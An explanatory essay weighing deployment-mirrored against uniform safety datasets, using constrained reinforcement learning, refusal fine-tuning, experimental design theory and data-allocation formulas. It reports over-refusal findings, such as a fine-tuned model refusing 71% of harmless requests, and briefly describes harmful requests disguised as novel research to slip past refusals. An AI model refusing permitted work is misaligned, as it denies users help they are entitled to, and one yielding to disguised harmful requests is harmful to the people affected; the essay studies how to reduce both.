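# Should safety datasets cover the tradeoff space uniformly or mirror deployment?

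## What are the two ways to fill a safety dataset?

A safety dataset is a collection of examples from which a machine-learning system learns a safety constraint, a limit on harm that it must respect while pursuing its task. The examples may be records of careful and reckless car journeys, or requests to a chatbot paired with the replies its developers want. There are two ways to decide how many examples of each kind to include. One is to match the deployment distribution, the proportions in which cases occur when the system is in use. The more closely a dataset matches those proportions, the more representative it is. The other is uniform coverage, which divides a chosen space of possible cases into regions and gives each region the same share of the data. The two methods produce very different datasets when dangerous cases are rare.

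### Learning a limit from driving records

The usual mathematical statement of a safety constraint comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act so as to collect reward. A *policy* is the system's rule for choosing an action in each situation. A *trajectory*, written $\tau$, is the record of one episode: the situations, the actions, and the reward and cost of every step. Reward measures progress on the task and cost measures harm. Adding them up over the episode gives a total reward $R(\tau)$ and a total cost $C(\tau)$. Write $\bar R(\pi)$ and $\bar C(\pi)$ for the averages of these totals over the episodes that a policy $\pi$ produces. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the problem as finding the policy $\pi$ that solves

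$$\max_{\pi}\ \bar R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar C(\pi)\le\kappa .$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest average reward among those whose average total cost per episode is at or below the threshold $\kappa$. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process, and *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this formulation. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the learner has only a fixed record of past behaviour and cannot run new trials to find out what the record lacks.

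Every trajectory is a point on a plane, with total cost on the horizontal axis and total reward on the vertical. This cost-reward plane is one example of a tradeoff space, a space that places each example by how useful and how harmful its behaviour is. Here are four invented drives across a town, with points for progress, penalties for near misses and a cost threshold of 10:

| Drive | Total reward | Total cost |
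|---|---|---|
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 |
| Drives carefully | 70 | 4 |
| Speeds through the crossings | 95 | 30 |
| Gets lost and clips the kerbs | 40 | 25 |

The parked car is safe but useless. The speeding drive is what Liu and colleagues describe as tempting but risky, because a learner that mainly maximizes reward will copy it.

The constraint applies to the average cost, so a policy can satisfy it and still speed some of the time. A policy that drives carefully four times in five and speeds the fifth time has an average cost of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 30 = 9.2, which is under the threshold, and an average reward of 75, which is higher than careful driving alone earns. Some work therefore uses a stricter rule. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026), for example, requires the total cost to stay at zero.

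### Learning when to refuse

A language model faces a similar problem when it must either answer a request or refuse it. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the constrained problem to this choice. Crowdworkers ranked pairs of replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and marked a reply as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The researchers used these judgements to train a reward model, which scores helpfulness, and a cost model, which scores harmfulness. A refusal scores roughly as the parked car does, with low cost and low reward.

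Dai and colleagues first stated the constraint strictly, so that no reply to any request could have a cost above zero. They judged that too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and instead limited the average cost over a distribution of requests. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses the same averaged form. Averaging makes the definition of safety depend on the composition of the data, because the average cannot be calculated without specifying how often each request occurs.

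Supervised fine-tuning is a simpler method: developers take an existing model and train it further on requests with the desired replies attached. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the usual objective as

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\sum_{\text{harmful}}\ell(\text{request},\text{refusal})+(1-\alpha)\sum_{\text{harmless}}\ell(\text{request},\text{answer}),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the harmful examples count.

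A model trained this way can fail in two ways. It may comply with harmful requests, and the attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests it complies with. It may also refuse a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, which is called over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) uses a question about where to shoot a good photo. Developers measure the two failures separately. Anthropic, for instance, reports both in the July 2026 system card (a safety report published with a model) for Claude Opus 5.

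Xue and colleagues trace over-refusal to the harmful examples. A request for help with a fake testimonial video contains the innocent phrases "can you help me" and "create a video", and training teaches the model to associate the whole sentence with refusal. To test this, they had another language model remove the harmful part of each training request. Before fine-tuning, a version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests. After fine-tuning on harmful examples alone, it refused all of them. With harmless examples added and $\alpha$ lowered to 0.2, it still refused 71%. Harmful examples therefore teach a model to over-refuse as well as to refuse, and harmless examples correct this only if they are of the right kind or number.

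### Ten thousand requests in four regions

Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 training examples, and the requests its model receives fall into four regions in the proportions below.

| Region | Example | Share of use | Mirrored set | Uniform set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A recipe for lentil soup | 96% | 9,600 | 2,500 |
| Harmless but alarming in wording | How to kill a Python process | 3% | 300 | 2,500 |
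| Plainly harmful | How to break into an office and steal files | 0.9% | 90 | 2,500 |
| Harmful in disguise | The same burglary, as research for a novel | 0.1% | 10 | 2,500 |

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, point out that people use "representative sample" for both kinds of dataset, and propose separate measures. For coverage they use entropy, $-\sum_i s_i\log s_i$, where $s_i$ is the share of the data in region $i$. With natural logarithms, the mirrored set has an entropy of 0.19 and the uniform set 1.39, the maximum for four regions. For likeness to the population they use distances between distributions. The simplest here is the share of examples that would have to move to another region to match deployment, which is zero for the mirrored set and 71% for the uniform one. No dataset can score best on both measures unless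 deployment cases are spread evenly across the regions.

The proportions matter for testing as much as for training. A safety test might measure how often a model complies with harmful requests, as a share of all requests. A model that answers everything scores 1% on its actual traffic, so it meets a 1% threshold without having learned any constraint. The same model scores 50% on the uniform set. Over-refusal rates also depend on the dataset. A model that refuses every alarming but harmless request refuses 3% of real requests and 25% of the uniform set.

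### Presence, share and weight

The question "How much of the data should be of this kind?" combines three choices: which cases to include, what share of the data each kind gets, and how much weight each example carries in the loss. The language-model training software in *DataFlex* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has separate components for selecting samples, mixing sources and weighting individual examples. The three choices are not interchangeable, even though doubling an example's weight is equivalent in theory to including it twice.

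The two approaches differ most clearly when the data lacks a kind of case. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* uses records with no unsafe steps, or at most 100. Reweighting cannot add missing examples, so the method gives the learner a description of the constraint as well as the data.

A region's share of the dataset is different from its weight in training. *DomainPilot* (2026) notes that reweighting doesn't change which samples the model sees or in what proportion. Importance weighting multiplies each example's loss by its region's target share divided by that region's share of the data. To make the mirrored set count as uniform, a developer would give each disguised request a weight of 0.25/0.001 = 250 and each ordinary request a weight of about 0.26. Every region would then carry a quarter of the total weight, but the quarter for disguised requests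 would come from ten requests, each counted 250 times, while the uniform set has 2,500 disguised requests that can all differ.

There is also evidence that the effect of weighting fades as training continues. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, with weights on the two classes ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. After enough passes through the data, the weights had almost no visible effect on how often the networks answered "dog". Removing examples of one class did change the answers. A plausible reason is that weights matter only when a network must accept an error on one example to avoid an error on another, and a large network can fit every training example. A penalty on large parameters restored part of the effect. In the language model BERT, the fading took more than 100 passes, while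 fine-tuning normally takes three or four, so weights may well keep much of their effect in a short fine-tuning run.

### Uniform over which space?

An instruction to make the data uniform must specify which space to cover and how to divide it. Splitting the ordinary requests above into work and personal requests makes five regions with 2,000 examples each. This raises the share of ordinary requests from 25% to 40%, though nothing about the users has changed.

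*SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of whether language models refuse unsafe requests, shows that a dataset can be uniform in one respect but not in another. It sorted ten earlier safety datasets into 44 categories of harm and found that fraud and system intrusion were heavily over-represented, while self-harm and privacy violations were scarce. Its own dataset covers the categories evenly, with ten requests in each, 440 in all. But every request is unsafe, so the dataset doesn't cover harmful and harmless requests evenly, and a test on it alone cannot detect over-refusal.

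A dataset can also cover outcomes evenly without covering inputs evenly. Liu and colleagues thin out the crowded parts of the cost-reward plane when they assemble their driving and robot data, which spreads the trajectories over outcomes. But a dataset with 100 drives in every cell of that plane could come entirely from dry roads at midday, so a policy trained on it would have no examples of driving in rain. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard similarly warn that sampling from the sparse parts of a space helps a minority group only if the group lies in those parts. They cite work on image collections in which sampling for geometric variety did not necessarily improve the balance between men and women, because pictures of the two could be too similar in the chosen space.

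### Past traffic, future traffic and the policy's own path

"Mirror deployment" is ambiguous too, because a developer can measure only the proportions of past traffic, and those proportions change. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to over 70% in about a year. A dataset that matched the earlier proportions would have had far too few non-work messages by the end of that period.

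For a system that acts over many steps, deployment can also mean the situations its own actions lead it into. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) studies policies that learn by copying an expert, and its tests include steering in a racing game. If such a policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the situations the expert meets, it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ errors over $T$ steps when it drives by itself. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, that is up to 10 errors, against 0.1 if errors did not compound. They compound because one mistake puts the car somewhere the expert never went, where the next mistake is more likely. If the expert never leaves the lane, a dataset that mirrors the expert's driving contains no examples of getting back into it.

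Conversations are somewhat like this. If the model refuses a plainly harmful request, the user may disguise the request and try again, in which case the 0.1% in the example would depend partly on how the model behaves.

### The case for each side

The argument for mirroring is that it trains a model to minimize average error on real traffic, which is the error users experience. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compared the two approaches on US census data, predicting the incomes of Californians from samples of 31,306 people. The model trained on a mirrored sample had a mean squared error of 0.792, compared with 0.832 for the model trained on a sample spread evenly over the input space. Income prediction with a linear model is very different from safety training, so the direction of the difference is more informative than its size. In the running example, a model that wrongly refused 1% of ordinary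 requests would turn away almost as many requests as there are harmful ones. Only a quarter of the uniform set's examples come from the ordinary region, and half of all its examples call for a refusal, compared with one in a hundred real requests. A model trained on it could easily learn to refuse too often.

Advocates of uniform coverage can reply that average performance is the wrong thing to protect. If one disguised request can lead to a burglary, or something far worse, its share of traffic is a poor guide to its importance, and ten examples can hardly cover the variety of disguises. Proportions also change, and the census comparison favours the even spread when they do. When Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard applied the California models to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the model trained on the evenly spread sample did better in 41 of those 50, with an average improvement of 4%. Within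 California, that model also showed less disparity between its predictions for Native Americans, who make up 0.9% of the data there, and those for White people.

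## Where does the theory of experimental design place the training points?

Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics that studies where to take measurements. A chemist with a budget for twenty runs must choose twenty temperatures, and a developer with a budget for 10,000 labelled requests must choose which requests to label. Statisticians have worked out exact answers for simple models. Those answers depend largely on whether the fitted model has the right form, and can depend surprisingly little on how often each case occurs.

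### Measuring accuracy in advance

The basic theory concerns linear models, which have the form

$$y=\theta_1 f_1(x)+\dots+\theta_k f_k(x)+\varepsilon .$$

Here $x$ is a case and $y$ is the result of measuring it. The analyst knows the functions $f_j$ but not the $k$ coefficients $\theta_j$, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has the same variance $\sigma^2$ everywhere. The model only has to be linear in the coefficients, so a parabola counts too. The running example is a straight line on the interval from −1 to 1, which has two coefficients, an intercept and a slope, so $k=2$. In this example, $x$ could be how alarming a request sounds and $y$ the harmfulness score an annotator gives it.

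A design is a list of points $x_i$, each with a share $s_i$ of the measurements. Its *information matrix* is

$$M=\sum_i s_i\, f(x_i)f(x_i)^{\top},$$

where $f(x)$ is the column of values $f_1(x),\dots,f_k(x)$. Suppose the analyst takes $n$ measurements and fits the coefficients by least squares, which means choosing the ones that minimize the sum of squared errors. The estimates then have the covariance matrix $(\sigma^2/n)M^{-1}$, so a "larger" $M$ means more accurate coefficients. For a line whose training points balance around zero, $M$ has 1 and $c$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, where $c$ is the average of $x^2$ over the training points. The variance of the slope is $\sigma^2/(nc)$, so points far from the centre pin the slope down best.

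The variance of the predicted value at a case $x$ is $(\sigma^2/n)\,d(x)$, with $d(x)=f(x)^{\top}M^{-1}f(x)$. For the balanced line, $d(x)=1+x^2/c$. These formulas don't contain the results $y$. They also don't contain the unknown coefficients, a property of linear models that Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) stress in their review *Optimal experimental design*. An analyst can therefore calculate how accurate a design will be before collecting any data.

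### Three criteria and a theorem

To rank designs, the analyst has to reduce the matrix to a single number. Three criteria matter here. *D-optimality* minimizes the determinant of $M^{-1}$, which makes the joint confidence region for the coefficients as small as possible. *G-optimality* minimizes the largest prediction variance anywhere in the space. *I-optimality* minimizes the average prediction variance over a stated distribution of cases, which is uniform in the table below.

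| Criterion | Quantity to minimize | Value for the line | Half the points at each end | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Determinant of $M^{-1}$ | $1/c$ | 1 | 3 |
| G | Largest $d(x)$ | $1+1/c$ | 2 | 4 |
| I | Average $d(x)$ | $1+1/(3c)$ | 4/3 | 2 |

Placing the points equally at the two ends gives $c=1$, the largest value the interval allows, while spreading them evenly gives $c=1/3$. So by all three criteria, the best use of 10,000 examples is to put 5,000 at each extreme.

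*The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems* (Kiefer and Wolfowitz, 1960) explains why D and G agree. It proved that three statements about a design are equivalent in any linear model: it maximizes the determinant of $M$, it minimizes the largest $d(x)$, and its largest $d(x)$ equals $k$. The largest $d(x)$ can't be below $k$, because the average of $d(x)$ over the design's own points is the trace of $M^{-1}M$, which is always $k$, and a maximum can't be smaller than an average. The two-end design reaches $d(\pm1)=2=k$, so no other design is better by either criterion. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recommends using the theorem this way, to check a proposed design without comparing it with all the others.

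The theorem lets the shares $s_i$ be any fractions, but real datasets contain whole examples. Kiefer and Wolfowitz showed that rounding worsens the design by a factor of only about $1+1/n$, up to a constant, which is negligible for thousands of examples. In small designs of whole points, the D- and G-optimal choices can differ, as *Computing exact D-optimal designs by mixed integer second-order cone programming* (2013) notes. They can also differ when some of the data already exist. The textbook chapter *Design of Experiments* gives an example with two inputs between 0 and 1, a model with no intercept, and existing measurements at (0, 0) and (1, 0). Under the D-criterion, any third point on the opposite edge of the square is equally good. Under the G-criterion, the middle of that edge is best, because the worst prediction variance there is 1.25 times the noise variance, compared with 2 times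 if the third point is in a corner.

### Real traffic in the I-criterion

The I-criterion averages prediction variance over a chosen distribution, and a developer can choose the deployment distribution. The training set that minimizes this average usually doesn't have the same distribution as the real traffic.

Suppose that all real requests fall evenly between −0.1 and 0.1. The average of $x^2$ over this traffic is 1/300, so the average of $d(x)$ is $1+1/(300c)$. A dataset that mirrors the traffic has $c=1/300$ and an average variance of 2. Putting all the points at −1 and 1 reduces the average to 1.003, even though no training example is near a real request. If the true relationship is a straight line, we can best learn its height in the middle by measuring both ends and interpolating.

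More complicated models need more points, but still only a few. Huan and colleagues cite a classical result that the best design for a linear model with $k$ parameters needs at most $k(k+1)/2$ distinct points. For a cubic curve, four points are enough when prediction error is averaged evenly over the interval from −1 to 1. The optimal design in Wiens (2023), *Jittering and Clustering*, puts about 15% of the data at each end and 35% at each of ±0.447. Deployment traffic influences those shares, but the design is far from an even spread.

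A dataset that mirrors the traffic has an average variance of exactly $k$ on that traffic, by the trace calculation above. By the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, a D-optimal design has a variance of at most $k$ at every point in the space, so its average is at most $k$ on any traffic that stays within the space. The D-optimal design therefore does at least as well as mirroring, even when the developer doesn't know what the traffic looks like, but this guarantee depends on the model being correct.

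### When the line is wrong

Let the truth contain an extra term $bx^2$ while the analyst still fits a straight line. With balanced training points, least squares absorbs the average of the extra term into the intercept, which rises by $bc$. On average the fitted line is then wrong by $b(c-x^2)$ at each $x$. This error is *bias*: it comes from the shape of the model, and more data will not remove it. The average of its square over the whole interval is

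$$b^2\left(c^2-\tfrac{2}{3}c+\tfrac15\right),$$

which is $\tfrac{8}{15}b^2$ for points at the two ends and $\tfrac{4}{45}b^2$ for an even spread, six times less. Adding the variance gives total errors of

$$\text{ends: }\ \tfrac43\,\tfrac{\sigma^2}{n}+\tfrac{8}{15}b^2,\qquad \text{even: }\ 2\,\tfrac{\sigma^2}{n}+\tfrac{4}{45}b^2 .$$

The even spread has lower error once $b^2$ exceeds $1.5\,\sigma^2/n$. With $\sigma=1$ and $b=0.1$, a bend that would be hard to see by eye among the noise, the two ends are still slightly better at 100 measurements, and the ranking changes at 150. With 10,000 measurements, the even spread has about a fifth of the error, and it would be better for any $b$ larger than 0.012. Variance shrinks as data accumulate but bias does not, so the case for the two ends applies only to small experiments.

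The two-end design also makes it impossible to detect the bend from the data. A straight line passes exactly through the averages of any two groups of points, so the fit looks perfect however wrong it is in the middle.

### Box and Draper's theorem

Box and Draper (1959) worked out the general case in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*. They complained that most earlier theory had treated sampling noise as the only source of error, and proposed assuming instead that every model is somewhat wrong. In their setup, the analyst fits a polynomial of degree $d_1$ by least squares, the true function is a polynomial of higher degree $d_2$, and the error matters only within a region of interest. They split the average squared error over that region into a variance part $V$ and a bias part $B$.

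Their theorem concerns the *moments* of the design. In one variable, the moment of order $j$ is the average of $x^j$ over the training points. If every moment up to order $d_1+d_2$ equals the corresponding moment of a uniform distribution over the region of interest, then $B$ is as small as possible, whatever the sizes of the missing terms.

The proof splits the bias into two parts. The first is the error of the best polynomial of degree $d_1$ over the region, which no choice of training points can change. The second is the average squared gap between that polynomial and the one that least squares would find from noiseless data. Least squares uses the data only through certain averages. When those averages match the averages over the region, the two polynomials are the same and the gap is zero.

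For a line fitted to a quadratic truth, the theorem requires moments up to order three: a mean of zero, an average $x^2$ of 1/3 and an average $x^3$ of zero. An even spread satisfies this, but so does a design with half its points at −0.577 and half at 0.577. If the truth also has a cubic term, the average of $x^4$ must be 1/5. The two-point design does not meet this condition, and its squared bias from the cubic term is about twice that of the even spread. The more complicated the truth might be, the more moments have to match, and in the limit only the even spread matches them all.

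Box and Draper thought that limit was unrealistic because it assumes that very high powers of $x$ matter as much as low ones, whereas most functions that people measure are fairly smooth. They therefore recommended exactly even spacing only for someone completely ignorant of the function. They also wanted a design that would reveal a wrong model, and a large fourth moment helps to detect a quadratic bend. The most extreme design of this kind puts two points far out and all the rest in the centre, but they rejected it because it would go badly wrong if the true function contained a cubic term.

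### Uniform with respect to what?

The word "uniform" appears in the theorem because Box and Draper averaged the error evenly over the region, so the theorem does not support uniform coverage in general. They mention in passing a generalization to unequal weights, unpublished work by the statistician C. L. Mallows, but its main conclusion is easy to reach directly. Least squares on a very large sample from a distribution finds the model with the smallest average squared error *on that distribution*. If the errors that matter are those on real traffic, no design has less bias than one that mirrors deployment.

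The earlier conclusion about mirroring therefore reverses when the model is wrong. The table below gives the total average squared error of three datasets, in units of $\sigma^2/n$, for the example with $b=0.1$, $\sigma=1$ and 10,000 measurements.

| Training points | Error if traffic stays within −0.1 to 0.1 | Error if traffic covers −1 to 1 evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Half at each end | 100 | 55 |
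| Even over −1 to 1 | 12 | 11 |
| Even over −0.1 to 0.1 | 2 | 121 |

The mirrored dataset, in the last row, is the best of the three while the traffic stays narrow but becomes the worst if the traffic widens, mainly because points so close together give a poor estimate of the slope. The figure for the even spread stays close to 11 or 12. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard's census models showed a milder form of the same pattern inside and outside California, as expected if income is not quite a linear function of the census variables.

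### How far inward should the points move?

Training points far from the centre reduce variance, while points closer in reduce bias when the error is averaged over the whole region. Box and Draper measured the spread of the points by their root-mean-square distance from the centre, $\sqrt c$. The best value is 0.58 with bias alone, 0.62 when variance and bias contribute equally, and still only 0.72 when variance contributes four times as much as bias. With variance alone, the best design would place points as far out as the experimenter could reach, even outside the region of interest. Box and Draper concluded that if an experimenter had to ignore one kind of error, it might be better to ignore variance.

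Draper and Guttman (1992) reached a similar result by a different method in *Treating Bias as Variance for Experimental Design Purposes*. They treated the coefficients of the missing terms as random and added the resulting scatter to the prediction variance. Their formula allows any weight function over the region, though their examples weight the region evenly. For a plane fitted over a circle of radius 1, with four measurements at the corners of a square, the corners should lie about 0.76 from the centre if the missing quadratic terms are about as large as the noise. If the variance of the missing terms is only a fifth of the noise variance, the corners move out to 1.04, just beyond the circle.

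These figures suit small experiments but not large datasets. In Draper and Guttman's formula, the best distance shrinks towards zero as the number of measurements grows, because the formula counts the error that the missing terms cause in the fitted coefficients but not the error from leaving those terms out of the predictions. In Box and Draper's analysis, the best distance stops shrinking at 0.58, which makes more sense.

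Both pairs of authors assumed that the missing terms are polynomials. Wiens (2025), in *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias*, considers the worst departure of any shape, subject to a limit on its overall size. The design with the smallest worst-case bias is then exactly uniform, and the design with the smallest average variance is the I-optimal one. Designs between these two minimize a weighted sum of variance and worst-case bias. Wiens proved that the same designs also minimize variance while keeping bias below a chosen limit. For a line with 40 possible measurement points, his formulas imply that spreading the measurements evenly, instead of placing them at the two ends, raises the variance by about half and divides the worst squared bias by 20.

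That exchange looks very favourable to the even spread, and the ideal compromise is not much better. In 1975 Peter Huber derived the best design for fitting a line when variance and bias count equally. It is about four times as dense at the ends as in the middle. Its combined loss is 2.31 in Wiens's paper on jittering, and the same formula gives 2.5 for an even spread, only 8% more. Someone who doubts the model but has no specific suspicion about how it fails loses little by choosing uniform coverage.

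Wiens had shown in earlier work that if the possible cases form a continuum, any fixed, finite list of points has unlimited worst-case error. This is because the truth could depart from the model at exactly those points and hardly anywhere else. The jittering paper's remedy is to choose points at random from small intervals around the planned ones. Taking one random point from each interval worked better than drawing all the points at random from the intervals together. A safety dataset built from a few dozen templates, each repeated many times, has a similar weakness, because the templates may share some quirk that real requests lack.

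Wrong labels need not change the plan much. Some fitting methods limit the influence of outlying or erroneous results. Hu and Wiens (2026), in *Minimax Robust Designs for M-Estimated Models*, found that designs optimal for least squares are also optimal for these methods in large samples, after a small adjustment to one constant.

### Filling the space without a model

An analyst who is unwilling to specify a model can use a *space-filling* design. These designs rest on the weaker assumption that predictions are more reliable near measured cases, so the aim is to leave no large gaps between points.

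Two standard designs make this precise. A *maximin distance* design makes the smallest distance between any two training points as large as possible. For five points on the interval from −1 to 1, the design is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. A *minimax distance* design makes the largest distance from any case to its nearest training point as small as possible. On the same interval, its five points are −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8, so every case is within 0.2 of a measurement. If the unknown function never changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance and the measurements are noiseless, then copying the nearest measurement gives an error of at most $0.2L$. This guarantee doesn't require a polynomial model or an information matrix, which is the main attraction of such designs when the function is unknown.

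Drawing points at random from a uniform distribution rarely spreads them evenly. *Design of Experiments* gives the example of five variables, each split at its midpoint, which makes 32 regions. The chance that 32 random points land one in each region is about 2 in 10 trillion. *Latin hypercube sampling* is a simple improvement that divides the range of every variable into $n$ intervals and places $n$ points so that each interval of each variable contains exactly one. With two variables and three points, there are nine cells and six permitted arrangements. An arrangement along a diagonal leaves two corners empty, so analysts often generate many Latin hypercubes and keep one whose points are well separated.

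A Latin hypercube can also mirror deployment. If the intervals have equal probability instead of equal width, the points follow the distribution of real cases while still covering the range of each variable. *Design of Experiments* recommends this version for working out how uncertainty in the inputs affects the output, and the equal-width version for finding the best settings of a product. So the choice between mirroring and uniform coverage depends on what the predictions are for. Either way, filling a space with many variables takes far more points than is practical.

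Space-filling methods need a measure of distance, which is easy to define for driving records but hard to define for text. "How to kill a Python process" is close to a violent request in wording but far from one in meaning, so a design that fills the space under one measure may leave large gaps under the other.

### Neural networks and safety boundaries

The formulas above do not carry over directly to a neural network because, as Huan and colleagues explain, the information matrix in a nonlinear model depends on the coefficients the data are supposed to estimate. An analyst can start with a best guess and revise the design as data arrive, plan for the worst possible coefficient values, or average over a prior distribution. The agreement between D- and G-optimality holds only in a weaker form. *Optimal experimental design and some related control problems* (2008) states it for one given set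 of coefficients, with prediction variances that are valid for large samples.

The classical D-, G- and I-criteria are also undefined when a model has more coefficients than training examples, because its information matrix then has no inverse. Bayesian versions avoid this by adding prior knowledge to the matrix, but the developer must then specify a prior over perhaps billions of network weights.

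Box and Draper's line is biased because it can't bend to follow the true function. A large network can usually fit every training example, so its errors tend to fall between the examples or outside their range. The argument for leaving no large gaps therefore seems more relevant to a network than the argument for matching moments. As with the line, though, concentrating the data on a few extreme cases is probably efficient only if the model already handles the cases in between correctly.

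The criteria so far all measure the size of the prediction error, but under a safety constraint, a model that must answer or refuse only needs to put each request on the correct side of a boundary. Suppose the true harmfulness of a request is $h(x)=x+0.3x^2-0.5$ and the model should refuse whenever $h(x)$ is positive, which puts the true boundary at 0.44. Without noise, a line fitted to training points at the two ends puts the boundary at 0.20, so the model wrongly refuses requests in 12% of the interval. An even spread of points puts it at 0.40, for an error of 2%. Two clusters on either side of the true boundary, at 0.34 and 0.54, put it at 0.439, for an error of about 0.1%. At $x=-1$ this last line is off by 0.62, much more than the other two, but the model still correctly answers because the predicted score is well below zero.

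The direction of the error also matters. In this example the misplaced boundaries produce only over-refusal. With the opposite bend, $h(x)=x-0.3x^2-0.5$, the true boundary is at 0.61, but the line fitted to the two ends puts it at 0.80. The model would comply with every harmful request between those points. An average of squared errors weights over-refusal and harmful compliance equally, though a developer may consider one far worse.

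Putting the data near the boundary requires knowing roughly where it is. One way to find it is to collect data in rounds, spreading the first examples evenly and placing later ones where the model switches from complying to refusing. On a line there is only one such place, but real requests cover many subjects and can be disguised in many ways, so the boundary has many parts. Later rounds can refine only the parts that had first-round examples close enough to reveal them.

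## How should a fixed budget be split between common and rare cases?

Experimental design is a way to choose individual training points, but most developers make the coarser decision of how many of their 10,000 examples should come from each region of the space. An extra example helps far more in a region that has ten than in one that has thousands, so the best split depends on how quickly the benefit of extra data shrinks. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula based on this idea.

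### The allocation rule

Rolf and colleagues divide a population into groups, which in the running example are the four regions of requests. Group $g$ makes up a share $\gamma_g$ of real cases and a share $\alpha_g$ of the $n$ training examples, so it has $n_g=\alpha_g n$ examples. They assume that the error on the group is roughly

$$\sigma_g^2\,n_g^{-p}+\tau_g^2\,n^{-q}+\delta_g .$$

The first term falls as the group gets more examples of its own, at a rate set by $p$. Its size also depends on $\sigma_g^2$, which measures how hard the group is to learn. The second term falls as the whole dataset grows, because the model can use data from one group to learn about others. The third term is error that no amount of data removes.

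A simple case with $p=1$ is a linear model where all groups share slopes but each has its own intercept. Every example helps estimate the slopes, but only a group's own examples help estimate its intercept, so the intercept adds an error proportional to $1/n_g$.

The average error on real cases weights each group's error by $\gamma_g$. When $n$ is fixed, the split affects only the first term, so the developer needs to minimize

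$$\sum_g \gamma_g\,\sigma_g^2\,\alpha_g^{-p}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_g\alpha_g=1 .$$

At the best split, moving a little data from one group to another cannot reduce the average, so a little extra data must be worth the same in every group. Its value in group $g$ is $p\,\gamma_g\sigma_g^2\,\alpha_g^{-(p+1)}$, the rate at which the sum falls as $\alpha_g$ rises. Setting this equal to one constant for all groups gives the rule:

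$$\alpha_g\ \propto\ \left(\gamma_g\,\sigma_g^2\right)^{1/(p+1)} .$$

If the groups are equally hard, each share is proportional to $\gamma_g$ raised to a power between 0 and 1. As $p$ grows, the power falls from near 1 to near 0, and the dataset goes from nearly mirroring deployment to nearly uniform. The rule is therefore a compromise between the two approaches, and Rolf and colleagues proved that any group rarer than average gets at least its share of the population. A group can still get more than either approach would give it. In their example, four groups make up 68%, 30%, 1% and 1% of the population. With $p=1$, the second group gets 35% of the data, compared with 30% under mirroring and 25% under uniform coverage.

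A developer may care more about the group with the highest error than about the average. If the groups are equally hard, the group with the fewest examples has the highest error. Uniform coverage minimizes that error because it makes the smallest share as large as possible, which is $1/G$ for $G$ groups. If some groups are harder, they need larger shares. Suppose that $p=1$, and that disguised requests have a value of $4\sigma^2$ while the other three regions each have $\sigma^2$. The worst error is lowest when disguised requests get four-sevenths of the data and the other regions split the rest equally, which gives all four regions an error of $7\sigma^2/n$. Under uniform coverage, disguised requests would have an error of $16\sigma^2/n$.

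### The four regions again

The table applies the rule to the 10,000 requests, with $p=1$ and the same $\sigma$ everywhere. It leaves out the two terms that the split does not affect and gives errors in units of $\sigma^2/n$.

| Region | Share of use | Examples in best split | Error, mirrored | Error, uniform | Error, best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 7,658 (77%) | 1.04 | 4 | 1.3 |
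| Harmless but alarming in wording | 3% | 1,354 (13.5%) | 33 | 4 | 7.4 |
| Plainly harmful | 0.9% | 741 (7.4%) | 111 | 4 | 13.5 |
| Harmful in disguise | 0.1% | 247 (2.5%) | 1,000 | 4 | 40 |
| Average over real traffic | | | 4 | 4 | 1.64 |

Mirroring and uniform coverage have the same average error whenever $p=1$. In a mirrored set, a region's error is $1/\gamma_g$, so each region adds exactly 1 to the average, which is 4 for four regions. In a uniform set of four regions, every error is 4. The best split has less than half the average error of either, mainly because it moves about 2,000 examples from the ordinary region, where they barely reduce error, to the rare ones. Its worst error is ten times the uniform set's and 1/25 of the mirrored set's.

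Mirroring and uniform coverage have the same average error when $p$ is 1, but mirroring has the lower average below that and uniform coverage above it. If $p$ is 0.5, the average errors in units of $\sigma^2/\sqrt n$ are 1.28 for mirroring, 2 for uniform coverage and 1.19 for the best split, so a developer who cares only about the average could mirror deployment and lose very little. But the error on disguised requests would be 32, compared with 11 in the best split and 2 in the uniform set.

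The figure of 1,000 for disguised requests is only a rough guide, because the formula applies only above some minimum number of examples per group. Rolf and colleagues put that minimum at between 50 and 2,500 for their datasets, and the mirrored set has ten disguised requests.

### When some errors are worse than others

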